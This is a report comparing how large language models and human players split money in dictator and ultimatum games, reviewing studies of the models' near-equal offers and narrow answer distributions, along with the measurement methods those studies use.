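# Near-equal splits and narrow response distributions when language models play fairness games

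## The two games, how people play them, and how a language model is tested

The dictator game and the ultimatum game are short experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Economists have used them for decades to study fairness and bargaining, because the rules are quick to explain and people do not behave as the simplest theory predicts. More recently, researchers have tested large language models on the same games. These models are the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, and they produce text by predicting what comes next. Some researchers want to know how a model would act when it makes decisions for someone. Others hope models could stand in for human subjects, because experiments with people cost more and take longer.

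Many of these models offer about half, which is more than people typically give in the dictator game. The models also give nearly the same answer each time, while people's answers vary widely. The average offer and the spread of offers are separate findings, because whatever explains why a model gives $50 rather than $28 may not explain why it gives $50 nearly every time.

### The rules, and what self-interest recommends

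In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) decides how much of a sum such as $100 to give to a stranger (the recipient), who has to accept the amount. The giving share is the percentage that goes to the other player. If the dictator gives $30 of the $100, the giving share is 30%, and an equal split is a giving share of 50%. A dictator who cared only about their own money would keep all of it, since giving any away only leaves them with less.

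The ultimatum game adds a veto. The first player, here called the proposer, offers a division, and the responder accepts or rejects it. Both players are paid as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder rejects. In the notation of *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), the proposer picks shares x and y that add up to the whole sum p, the responder picks δ = 1 (accept) or δ = 0 (reject), and the payoffs are δx and δy. A responder who cares only about money accepts any y above zero. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount, which is $1 if the players deal in whole dollars.

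That prediction requires slightly more than self-interest. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything under $40 and the proposer offers exactly $40. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is also an equilibrium, and a similar one exists for any other amount. But a purely self-interested responder would not carry out the threat if offered $10, because refusing costs the responder $10. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring that each player's plan still make sense at every point the game could reach. The $1 offer follows only under this condition, which they call subgame perfection. Güth and Kocher therefore find generous offers less awkward for the theory than refusals, since a proposer might have a selfish reason to give half, but a responder has none to turn down real money.

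A proposer who offers $45 in the ultimatum game may want to be fair or may fear rejection. The dictator game removes the second motive because the recipient cannot refuse. Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994 and found clearly larger offers in the ultimatum game, so fairness alone did not account for those offers. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, uses the term "strategic gift" for the extra amount that a proposer adds to avoid rejection.

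### What people give

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of some 25 years of dictator experiments is the usual human benchmark. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, takes from it an average giving share of about 28%. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) draws on the same meta-analysis to describe a distribution with two peaks, with one large group of people giving nothing and another giving half. The average falls between these groups, and people's choices do not cluster around it.

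Stricter selection of studies gives estimates close to Engel's 28%. *Social preferences across different populations* includes only anonymous games with at least $4 of real money at stake and no earlier game that could influence the choice. Across 144 such results, the mean share given is 25.3%, and the means of single experiments range from 6.3% to 47%. Adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others, raises the estimate to 30.6%.

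Estimates for the ultimatum game agree more closely. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4%, with 16.2% of offers rejected. *Social preferences across different populations* reports a mean offer of 41.5% over 96 results, or 42.6% after the adjustment. The most common offer is the equal split, which Güth and Kocher call an extremely robust phenomenon. Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%. They accept smaller offers less often, and below 20% the acceptance rate falls quickly towards zero. A few responders also reject offers above half.

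These refusals change which offer is best for a selfish proposer. Offering $50 almost certainly secures the other $50. Offering $20 leaves the proposer $80 if the responder accepts, so it earns more on average only if more than 62.5% of responders accept (50 divided by 80), and fewer than that do. Given how people respond, the most profitable offer is somewhere around 40% or the equal split. So a player who offers half in the ultimatum game, human or model, may be fair-minded or may be good at predicting responders. Offering half in the dictator game is much harder to explain as self-interest, because the recipient cannot refuse.

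Oosterbeek and colleagues could not pool data on how offers varied within each experiment, because papers seldom reported it, and they concede that averages are a crude summary of ultimatum data. Single experiments give a better picture of the variation. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the breakdown for the first one, which Güth and two co-authors published in 1982. Seven of the 21 proposers offered half, and the mean offer was 37%. Half was the most common offer, but two thirds of the proposers chose something else. A week later, with experienced players, only two of 21 offered half, the mean was 32%, and responders rejected five offers. The exact fractions are unreliable because the sample was so small.

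The human baseline also depends on the population. The regressions in *Social preferences across different populations* predict giving shares of 42% in the ultimatum game and 36% in the dictator game for the least developed country in the sample, a difference that is not statistically significant. For the most developed country, they predict 38% and 21%. A model that gave 36% as a dictator would therefore look typical compared with people in the least developed country but generous compared with people in the most developed.

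The equal split also seems to depend on nobody having earned the money. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned off the two roles, and proposers paid about twice as much for their position as responders did, equal splits almost disappeared and offers fell to around a third. Small changes to the available options can have as large an effect. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by John List in which the dictator started with $10, the recipient started with $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, with a peak at $2.50, the amount that leaves both players with $7.50. List then added the option of taking $1 from the recipient. Only 20% took it, but the peak at $2.50 vanished and the most common choice was to give nothing. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's meta-study in 2014 and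 found it robust except in its coding of the take option. They found that the option has a significant effect, where Engel had reported none.

### How a model becomes a subject

To test a model, a researcher sends it the game as text and reads a number from the reply. The text consists of a system prompt, which gives standing instructions, followed by a user's message, which describes the game. In Einwiller and colleagues' default set-up, the system prompt is one line telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The user's message tells the model that it has $10 and asks it to decide how to distribute the money between itself and a participant. This money is unearned, and people tend to split unearned money equally.

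Wording affects people too. Capraro and colleagues cite work by Kimmo Eriksson and others in which more responders reject a low offer when the button reads "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it reads "reducing the proposer's payoff". To limit the effect of any one phrasing, Einwiller and colleagues write ten neutral versions of the message and send each ten times, which gives up to 100 answers per model and setting. The model answers freely and may include reasoning. The same model then condenses its answer into two amounts or marks it as a refusal. The researchers discard refusals and malformed answers.

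In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) reused, almost word for word, the instructions from an ultimatum experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India, where the sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees. They added a sum of 200,000 rupees and a dictator version with minimal changes of wording. Two games, two levels of starting wealth and five sums make 20 combinations. They gave each combination to each model 150 times, for a total of 3,000 answers per model, and asked for a number with no explanation.

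A condition is one such fixed combination of model, prompt, sum and roles. Within-condition spread is how much the answers differ when a researcher repeats the same condition. Between-condition spread is how much the average answer changes when the sum, wording or role changes. A model can give nearly the same answer every time within each condition even if its average changes a lot between conditions. *Benevolent Dictators?* uses ten different wordings to collect the 100 answers for each setting, so the spread of those answers mixes both kinds. The study by Polachek and colleagues repeats a single prompt to collect the 150 answers for each combination.

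Some within-condition spread comes from a setting called temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more or less random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to "50" and 10% to "30". A hundred repetitions will produce about 90 fifties at temperature 1, about 99 at temperature 0.5, and about 75 at temperature 2. At a temperature near zero, every answer is the same, and the lack of variety results from the experimenter's choice of temperature. Both studies used default settings, which for Einwiller and colleagues meant a temperature of 1.0, so the answers roughly match the probabilities the model assigns.

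Each repetition also starts from a fresh context, so the model has no record of its earlier answers. Human players remember earlier games, and those in the 1982 experiment offered less the second time they played.

No money changes hands when a language model plays these games. The model cannot spend $10, and the other participant does not exist. The meta-analyses of human play, however, deliberately excluded experiments with imaginary money. Oosterbeek and colleagues left out four studies for this reason, and *Social preferences across different populations* applies the same rule to both games, on the grounds that a dictator might well choose differently when the earnings are hypothetical. Comparisons between models and people therefore usually set unpaid answers beside paid ones, which makes the human results a less exact benchmark than they appear.

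### One subject asked many times, or many subjects

If a model gives $50 in 148 of 150 runs, whether that is strange depends on what the answers represent. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) gives three possible readings. The model might be a single representative agent, whose answer corresponds to the most common human response. It might represent the whole population, with each answer a random draw from human behaviour. Or it might be a collection of identities, able to imitate many sorts of people once the prompt names one.

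The difference shows up in the arithmetic of variance. If g is the amount given, the variance across a human population splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid \text{person})] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{person}])$$

The first part of the variance is how much each person's answer varies if they are asked again, averaged over people. The second is how much people differ from one another. Suppose half the dictators always give nothing and the other half always give $50. The mean and the standard deviation are both $25, but each person always gives the same amount, so all of the variance comes from differences between people. A model that answered $50 every time would perfectly copy one person from the generous half but would be a very poor copy of the population. If it always answered $25 instead, it would have the right mean, but nobody in the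 population gives that amount.

If the model is one subject, we should expect narrow answers, and the fair comparison is with a single person who plays the same game repeatedly without remembering earlier rounds. Human experiments rarely measure how much such a person's answers would vary. If the model stands for a population, its answers should show both peaks, and narrowness is a failure. If it is a collection of identities, the spread of its answers to a bare prompt doesn't tell us much, and we should instead measure how far the answers move when the prompt supplies a persona, a description of someone for the model to adopt.

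Researchers have not settled on how to interpret variation in a model's answers, and their choice affects how models score. Mei and colleagues, who found chatbots more generous and less varied than people, treat the variation in a chatbot's answers as variation within a subject. They also measure how human a model is by how probable its answers are under the human distribution. Liang points out that a model could get the best possible score by giving the most common human answer every time, so this measure does not penalize a complete lack of variety.

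### The candidate explanations

A model is hyper-egalitarian if it offers an equal or near-equal split far more often than people do. A model that gives away $70 of its $100 is not hyper-egalitarian, because that split is as unequal as keeping $70. Researchers have suggested several reasons for the hyper-egalitarian pattern, mostly in a sentence or two at the end of a results section, so this report has to spell out what each reason predicts.

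Chat training may teach a model a norm of equal division. This training turns a base model, which is trained only to continue text, into an assistant, partly by training it on human preferences between answers. If the people who compare answers favour considerate ones, the assistant may learn to share evenly, regardless of what it had learned about how people really behave. Liang thinks that training for honesty and helpfulness probably explains the extra generosity. On this account, a chat model should offer more than its base model, and models from companies that train differently should make different offers. The veto should hardly matter, since the norm applies in both games. The prediction for spread is less definite, because training that rewards one correct answer would narrow the distribution, but training that merely rewards generosity could shift the whole distribution upwards without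 narrowing it. An assistant that has learned to put the other party first might also offer more than half.

Or the model may have a wrong picture of people. A fairness norm is what people think one ought to give, which can differ from what they do give, and much writing about sharing concerns the norm. Polachek and colleagues conjecture that models trained on internet text, which emphasizes fairness, fall back on socially desirable answers. Einwiller and colleagues list reliance on fairness as a safe answer among their possible causes. A model that mistook the norm for typical behavior would offer half even when imitating an ordinary person as well as it could. Asked how a hundred human dictators would behave, it should predict too many equal splits and too few people who keep everything. The bias should already be present in the base model, since it comes from the training text, and the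 spread of offers should be narrow because the norm is a single amount. A similar result appeared outside the games when Gati Aher and colleagues had models simulate people answering ten general-knowledge questions. The simulated people were too accurate, and in one case most of them got all ten right.

A third possibility is that the model has learned the variety in human behaviour but loses it when producing an answer, so that it gives one reply where a population would give many. This flattening predicts too little spread, whatever the average is. The average depends on how the variety is reduced. If the model settles on the human mean, it should give about $28 as a dictator and offer a little over $40 as a proposer. If it settles on the most common human answer, it should offer $50 as a proposer, but as a dictator it could land on either of the two peaks. Neither rule would produce $70.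 A flattened model should also describe the human distribution correctly when asked for it, and personas should restore much of the variety.

A simpler explanation than any of these is that the model gives freely because it has nothing to lose. Einwiller and colleagues mention the absence of self-interest or goals as a possible cause. If money means nothing to the model, it should be no less generous when the sum is larger or when the responder cannot veto the offer. But a player with no stake in the outcome has no more reason to give $50 than $5 or $95, so this explanation predicts scattered or arbitrary answers unless something else leads the model to choose half. It also implies that people who play for imaginary money should give more like the models do, which a researcher could test without using a model.

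## ChatGPT and five chatbot families against tens of thousands of human players

*Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) was one of the first papers to report that a chat model plays more fairly than people do. It compared the choices of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma with those of people in laboratory experiments. As the dictator, GPT-3.5 leaned towards fairness even more than the human participants did.

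Fairness is only one possible explanation for that result. Dodivers and Rafai, in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, describe it as a tendency to give away half, and they repeat the experiment with a multiplier on donations, which helps separate the possible motives. If each dollar given becomes three, a dictator with $100 who wants equal payoffs gives $25, which leaves both players with $75. One who wants the largest combined payoff gives everything, and one who picks half because it is the obvious number still gives $50. Without the multiplier, giving half also equalizes the payoffs, and the combined payoff is $100 whatever the dictator does, so a gift of $50 is consistent with all three motives. The larger studies below have the same ambiguity.

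### The ChatGPT models of March 2023

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared chatbots with a far bigger human sample. They concentrated on the 1 March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo ("ChatGPT-3") and the 14 March 2023 version of GPT-4 ("ChatGPT-4"). OpenAI has since replaced both, so the results show how early chat models played.

The human data came from MobLab Classroom, a platform teachers use to run economics experiments with their classes. The data cover 88,595 players from 59 countries between 2015 and 2023. Most were college or high school students, and more than half of the sessions took place in the United States. In the dictator game, players gave an average of $25.68 out of $100, close to the 25 to 28% in the meta-analyses.

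The chatbots got the same instructions as the students. In the dictator game, the model reads that it is paired with another player, that it decides how to divide $100, and that the other player receives whatever amount it chooses. It must then give a single concrete choice, with the amount for the other player in square brackets. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses nearly the same dictator prompt, leaving out little more than the opening greeting. In the ultimatum game, the responder names the lowest amount it would accept rather than reacting to a particular offer.

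Mei and colleagues ran each role in 30 separate sessions, at a temperature of 1 and with the default helpful-assistant system prompt. They dropped unusable answers without replacing them, which removed about 13% of ChatGPT-3's answers in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games and about 1% of ChatGPT-4's. Because each role had a single standard wording, the standard deviations below measure how much answers varied within a single condition.

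| Model and role | Most common answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3, dictator's gift | $30 | $35.2 | $13.5 | $20–80 |
| ChatGPT-4, dictator's gift | $50 | $50 | $0 | $50 only |
| ChatGPT-3, proposer's offer | $40 | $45.2 | $12.1 | $30–70 |
| ChatGPT-4, proposer's offer | $50 | $50 | $0 | $50 only |
| ChatGPT-3, lowest acceptable offer | $30 | $32.5 | $14.7 | $1–50 |
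| ChatGPT-4, lowest acceptable offer | $1, with a second peak at $50 | – | – | – |

ChatGPT-4 gave half in every usable session, both as dictator and as proposer. ChatGPT-3 was closer to the students in both the average and the spread of its gifts, although it never gave less than $20, whereas some students kept everything. Its most common gift was $30, which differs from the tendency towards half that Brookins and DeBacker found in GPT-3.5. Differences in wording might explain the discrepancy. When Mei and colleagues added a request to explain the choice, ChatGPT-3's average gift rose from $35.2 to $46.2 and its most common gift became $50. Mentioning a game host who hands over the money raised the average to $41.7. Neither change affected ChatGPT-4's gifts, nor did telling it that it was a mathematician, a journalist or an investment fund manager.

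The two models also reacted differently to the veto. ChatGPT-3 offered about $10 more as a proposer than it gave as a dictator, a strategic increase similar to the one people make. ChatGPT-4 offered no more as a proposer, as we should expect if it follows a norm of equal division regardless of the game. But its ultimatum offers are weak evidence for that norm, because an even split was also very profitable. Against responders drawn from the MobLab data, offering $50 earned ChatGPT-4 an average of $45.98, which means that about 92% of the students would have accepted. The students earned only $33.51 as proposers. Other students would have rejected about 31% of their offers, roughly twice the rejection rate that Oosterbeek and colleagues found across earlier experiments, so cautious offers were unusually profitable in this population.

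ChatGPT-4 always gave $50 as a dictator, but at the same temperature, the minimum it would accept as a responder was split between $1 and $50. Fewer than a fifth of the students would accept as little as $1. Telling the model that it was a mathematician moved most of its answers to $1, and telling it that it was a legislator moved most of them to $50. The sampling settings therefore did not force identical answers, and whatever removed the variety from ChatGPT-4's gifts did not remove it from every choice it made.

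### A Turing test on single choices

Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator should try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. Mei and colleagues apply the idea to choices in games. For each game and role, they draw one action at random from the chatbot's answers and one from the students' answers, then compare how common the two actions are among the students. The chatbot wins the round if its action is more common, ties if the two are equally common, and loses otherwise. They repeat this 10,000 times.

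Suppose that 36 of every 100 people give nothing as dictators, 17 give half, and the other 47 choose various amounts that are each less popular than half. These round numbers follow the two-peaked pattern in Engel's meta-analysis. A player who always gives half beats the 47, ties with the 17 and loses to the 36. A player who always gives nothing beats 64 people and ties with 36. A model that copies the population's distribution perfectly wins exactly as often as it loses, so it does worse than either player who repeats one answer.

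The published results show the same pattern. In the dictator game, ChatGPT-4 was scored as more humanlike than a human player in 45.6% of rounds, equally humanlike in 20.6% and less humanlike in 33.9%. When Mei and colleagues compared two random students as a benchmark, wins and losses were about equal, at 39.7% and 39.5%.

ChatGPT-4 always gave $50, so its ties imply that about 20.6% of the students gave $50 too. It lost 33.9% of rounds, which means that only one amount was more popular than $50, because two such amounts would have made it lose more than 41%. That amount was almost certainly $0, so a program that always kept all the money would have won about two thirds of its rounds and lost none.

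ChatGPT-3 lost 75.4% of its rounds as a dictator, even though its answers were more varied than ChatGPT-4's and its average gift was $15 closer to the students' average. Few students gave $30, and the test doesn't reward a model for being near the average. A model that always gave $26 would match the human mean almost exactly but would probably lose nearly every round.

In the proposer role, $50 is the most common human answer, so ChatGPT-4 could not lose. It won 66.1% of rounds and tied the rest. Liang's objection that the score does not measure variety therefore matters in practice, because the best possible result in this role went to a model that gave the same answer every time. Mei and colleagues concede the general point in a footnote, which describes a different interrogator who knows how both the chatbot and people behave. That interrogator would easily identify ChatGPT-4. If one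 dictator gives $50 and the other gives $0, the $0 must come from the human, because ChatGPT-4 never gives it. The interrogator has to guess only when both give $50, which happens in about 21% of rounds. Mei and colleagues chose their own version because Turing's interrogator had no prior knowledge of the machine's behavior, which is a fair reason, but it means the verdict depends on what the interrogator is allowed to know.

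A larger sample would distinguish the model from human players even without prior knowledge. ChatGPT-4 gives $50 in ten answers out of ten. If a fifth of students give $50, the chance that ten random students all do so is about one in ten million. The test doesn't detect this repetition because it uses only one answer at a time.

The test is still useful, but it only shows whether a single choice would look odd coming from a person, and ChatGPT-4's $50 would not. The Santa Fe Institute, however, announced that GPT-4 was "statistically indistinguishable from humans", which is easy to take as a claim about the whole distribution. Mei and colleagues are more careful in the body of their paper. They note that the chatbots' answers are more concentrated than the students', though a single person asked repeatedly might be just as consistent. They still see a drawback, because one chatbot deals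 with a huge number of people and its behavior could displace a variety of human behaviors. Wadley, who wrote up the study for the University of Michigan, mentions product design, policymaking and education as areas where the narrowness matters.

### Five families of chatbots in 2024

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison beyond OpenAI in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, testing 17 models from five families, all available at the end of July 2024. They reported mainly on the flagships: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. They reused the prompts and human data from Mei and colleagues, and collected 50 valid answers per game from each model. Newer models have since replaced these too.

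Most of the flagship models offered $50 in both fairness games. In the dictator game, GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral Large 2 had almost exactly the same test scores as a constant $50 offer would. Claude and Gemini varied a little more, and the published fits imply average gifts of about $48 for Claude and $53 for Gemini.

The families differed more clearly as proposers. A model can lose a round only by offering something other than $50, the most common human offer, so its loss rate is the minimum share of its offers that differed from $50. Llama lost no rounds, Claude lost 35.3%, and Gemini lost 82.5%. A large share of Gemini's offers were between $90 and $99, which left it with $10 or less.

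Xie and colleagues interpret Gemini's offers as a sign of strong altruism. The offers are certainly not hyper-egalitarian, but altruism alone doesn't easily explain them, because Gemini gave only about half when it was the dictator. Gemini may instead have mixed up the two players' shares, since offers of $90 to $99 mirror the offers of $1 to $10 that a self-interested proposer might make. We can't tell which explanation is right from the bracketed amounts alone.

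The students' most common gift in the dictator game was $0, so a model that reduced human variety to the most common choice would keep all the money. None of the five flagships behaved this way. Something must make them prefer the peak at half to the larger peak at zero, whether it is a norm from chat training or a mistaken picture of people. Proposer offers cannot show whether a model is following a norm or copying the most common human choice, because $50 is both. Mei and colleagues also had no direct evidence from training. They knew of no sign that OpenAI had fine-tuned its models for behavior in these games, and preference training does not translate into a clear objective for dividing money.

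### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Because the Turing test looks at single actions, Xie and colleagues added a measure that compares whole distributions, the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each distribution as a pile of answers laid out along the line from $0 to $100. The distance is the smallest average amount by which we would have to move the answers in one pile to turn it into the other. For answers along a single line, it equals the area between the two cumulative distributions:

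$$W(P,Q) = \int |F_P(x) - F_Q(x)|\,dx$$

Here $F_P(x)$ is the share of answers in distribution P that are at or below x.

We can compare three imaginary models with a population in which half of the people give $0 and half give $50. Model A always gives $50. To match the population, we move half of its answers down by $50, so the distance is $25. Model B always gives $25. We move half of its answers down by $25 and the other half up by $25, so the distance is again $25. Model C gives $25 half of the time and $75 the other half. Moving every answer down by $25 reproduces the population exactly, so its distance is also $25.

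The three models otherwise differ. A has the wrong mean and no spread, B has the right mean and no spread, and C has the right spread around a mean that is too high. The Wasserstein distance is better than the Turing score for judging whether a model can stand in for a population, because only a model that reproduces the whole distribution gets a distance of zero. But a large distance can come from the mean, the spread or both, so anyone testing an explanation of one or the other still needs the mean and the standard deviation.

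No chatbot came close to the human distribution. Xie and colleagues report one distance for each pair of players across all the games, and the distances between the 17 models and the students ranged from 17.24 to 27.39. The closest model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they attribute its closeness to its relatively varied answers. Apart from Gemini, the flagship models were much closer to one another than to the students. The distances among GPT-4o, Llama, Claude and Mistral Large 2, which come from four different companies, ranged from 4.45 to 12.52, while each was more than 20 from the students.

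The two measures rank the models very differently. Llama had the best average score in the Turing test, winning 46.4% of rounds and losing 24.1%. Gemini had the worst score among the flagships, winning 29.9% and losing 52.9%. Yet their distances from the human distribution were almost identical, at 22.28 for Llama and 22.24 for Gemini. Llama kept giving the same common answers, which improved its Turing test score much more than its similarity to the human distribution.

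### What the weight on one's own payoff can identify

Both studies also ask what a player would have to want for its choices to make sense. They describe a player's preferences by a utility function with a weight b on the player's own payoff:

$$U_b = b \times \text{own payoff} + (1-b) \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

A player with b = 1 cares only about its own payoff, and a player with b = 0 cares only about its partner's. At b = 0.5 the two payoffs count equally, so the player wants the largest combined payoff.

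To estimate b, the researchers compute the expected utility of each possible action against partners drawn from the human data. They divide the utility of the player's chosen action by the highest utility any action could give, subtract the result from one, and square the difference. They average this over all of the player's choices to get an error, and choose the b with the smallest error. Across all games, Mei and colleagues find a best fit of b = 0.5 for both ChatGPT models and b = 0.6 for the students. Xie and colleagues also report 0.5 for the five flagships.

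The evidence for the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is weak. The published curves give the error at steps of 0.1 in b. For the students, the error is 0.05 at b = 0.5 and 0.04 at b = 0.6. For both ChatGPT models and three of the five flagships, the two values fit equally well to two decimal places. The curves do show that the chatbots' choices fit a selfless objective better than the students' choices do, but they give little basis for choosing a particular weight.

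The dictator game contributes nothing to the case for 0.5. If the dictator gives away g dollars out of 100, the utility at b = 0.5 is

$$0.5(100-g) + 0.5g = 50$$

for every possible g. A dictator who keeps everything gets the same utility as one who gives half or one who gives it all away, and each of them fits b = 0.5 perfectly. Xie and colleagues' own figures confirm this, with an error of 0.00 at b = 0.5 for all five flagships and for the students, a third of whom probably gave nothing. If b is even slightly above 0.5, the best choice is to keep everything, and if it is slightly below, the best choice is to give everything. No value of b makes $50 the uniquely best gift.

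In the ultimatum game, the best fit for the students and both ChatGPT models is b = 1, pure self-interest, because an even split earns a proposer nearly as much as any offer can. If these weights described motives, ChatGPT-4 would be entirely selfish in this game and indifferent to who got the money in the other, although it offered $50 every time in both.

The weight b is more informative in games where the players' choices change the total. In the prisoner's dilemma that Mei and colleagues used, both players get $400 if both cooperate and $300 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the other gets nothing. A player with b = 0.5 always does better by cooperating, because it raises the two players' average payoff from $350 to $400 against a cooperator and from $300 to $350 against a defector. ChatGPT-4 cooperated in the first round in 91.7% of sessions, compared with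 45.1% for the students. So b = 0.5 is informative about willingness to increase the total, but that information comes mostly from games other than the two in which players divide a fixed sum.

Xie and colleagues interpret the best fit of 0.5 as an emphasis on fairness. The linear formula does not support this, since it attaches no value to equality. Mei and colleagues point out the limitation themselves, and both papers add a second version that uses square roots:

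$$U_b = \left(b\sqrt{\text{own payoff}} + (1-b)\sqrt{\text{partner's payoff}}\right)^2$$

With b = 0.5, an equal split of $100 now has a utility of 50 and keeping everything has a utility of 25, so $50 is the best gift. ChatGPT-4's constant $50 matches this. The students' gifts fit best at about b = 0.7, where the best gift is about $16, though this is again an average that describes few of them.

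Both papers also estimate b with a method that can hide the spread of a player's choices. It assumes that a player chooses action k with a probability proportional to $e^{U_b(k)}$, so that better actions are more likely but none is certain. With the linear utility, Mei and colleagues estimate b = 0.500 for ChatGPT-4 as a dictator. At that value every gift has the same utility, so the fitted model predicts that ChatGPT-4 is equally likely to give any amount from $0 to $100, but it gave $50 every time. In this set-up, the estimate depends only on the average gift, so two players with the same average get the same b even if one always gives half and the other chooses at random. An average of $50 gives 0.500, ChatGPT-3's average of about $35 gives 0.509, and the students' average of about $26 gives 0.517.

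The errors from the earlier method do contain some information about spread. At b = 1, the best action for a dictator is to keep everything, so the error for a gift of g dollars is (g/100)². The students' average error of 0.11 and average gift of $25.68 imply a standard deviation of about $21, compared with $13.5 for ChatGPT-3 and zero for ChatGPT-4.

### Newer versions and larger models

Xie and colleagues also compared successive versions of the same models. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 gave more concentrated answers than older versions in every game except one about risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo's most common answers mostly stayed the same across versions, but its answers became less varied as an ultimatum responder and in two other games. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the distance from the human distribution rose from 17.24 to 19.02 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 20.38 to 25.47 for GPT-4.

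Larger models also tended to give less varied answers. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, gave more varied answers than the 70-billion-parameter version, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave more varied answers than the larger Claude 3 Opus. More varied answers were not always closer to human ones, though. Claude 3 Sonnet spread its answers more widely than Opus, but not where human answers fall, so its distance from the students was 27.39, the largest of all 17 models, compared with 23.41 for Opus.

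The movement away from human behavior also had exceptions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was closer to the students than Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer than any of the Claude 3 models. These finished products also differ in their training data and chat training, as well as in age and size. To find out how much of the narrowness comes from chat training, researchers have to compare a chat model with the base model it was made from.

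## Eight models in the dictator game under changed prompts

Mei and colleagues tried a few alternative wordings, but most of the comparisons so far used one fixed version of each game. A model that gives $50 in every session may be reacting to that particular version. In November 2025, Einwiller and colleagues tested whether the equal split in the dictator game persists when the prompt changes. They criticized earlier work because many researchers had ignored the system prompt and few had checked whether a slight rewording would have changed their results.

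### One change at a time

They tested eight chat models, each from a different company: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 mini, Meta's Llama 3 70B, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. From the default set-up, with its one-line system prompt and $10, they changed one thing at a time, trying eight versions of each:

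- The system prompts were an empty one, three very short ones, and four long ones that circulate as the system prompts of assistants from DeepSeek, Anthropic, xAI and Google.
- The sums included low and high whole numbers and numbers with 10 or 20 decimal places.
- The units included several currencies, sometimes the same currency written in different ways, as well as liters of water and kilograms of rice.

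Each version used the same ten phrasings of the game, each run ten times. Because only one thing changed at a time, we can't tell whether a long system prompt has the same effect when the sum is large as when it is $10.

Other researchers have used language models to generate rewordings. Einwiller and colleagues wrote theirs by hand because they doubted that generated ones would stay neutral. Using ten phrasings can make an estimate much more accurate. Suppose a model's average gift has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across phrasings. An estimate from a single phrasing will then typically be off by about 10 points, however often the researcher repeats it. With ten phrasings, the typical error falls to 10/√10, or about 3 points. Averaging doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording, though, so someone who uses it with only one phrasing gets no benefit.

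### Half from most models, and more than half from three

For most of the models, the central answer was to give half, whatever the system prompt, sum or unit. When they did not give half, they mostly gave more. Einwiller and colleagues plot the share that the dictator keeps but do not report an average for each model, so the table gives only the pattern they describe.

| Model | Departures from half | Long system prompts that raised giving |
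|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Very few | DeepSeek's |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Very few | None reported |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Not singled out | DeepSeek's and Grok's |
| Llama 3 70B | Often gave more than half | DeepSeek's and Grok's |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Often gave more than half; wording, sum and unit all mattered | DeepSeek's and Grok's |
| Grok 3 mini | Often gave more than half; erratic | None reported |
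| Mixtral 8x7B | Somewhat erratic, even with short system prompts | None reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Kept more than half more often than the others | None reported |

Their account is not entirely consistent. They describe DeepSeek as staying close to an equal split in every setting, but also list it among the models that a long system prompt made markedly more generous. They list Llama both among the models that two of the prompts shifted and among those whose splits did not change significantly. Both descriptions of each model could be true if its typical answer stayed at half while a minority of its answers moved. If a model gives $5 of its $10 in 60 runs and $7 in the other 40, its median gift is still $5, but its average rises to $5.80. They published no averages or statistical tests, so we don't know whether this happened.

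Although Qwen seems selfish compared with the other seven models, it may still give more than people do. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested the same versions of DeepSeek and Qwen on the games from Mei and colleagues and compared the answers with that study's student data. Both models gave significantly more as dictators than the students did, and so did GPT-4o, which always gave $50.

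Wang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's answers varied little. For each player, they divided the standard deviation of its answers by the size of the available range, then averaged the results over five roles in four games. The average was 0.030 for DeepSeek and 0.110 for Qwen, compared with 0.231 for the students. But they ran each model at its developer's default temperature, which was 0.3 for DeepSeek. If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, it gives that answer about 99% of the time at 0.3. Einwiller and colleagues still saw little variation from DeepSeek at a temperature of 1.0. If the service that ran the model applied that setting unchanged, this is better evidence that the model itself strongly favors one answer.

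### System prompts written for other products

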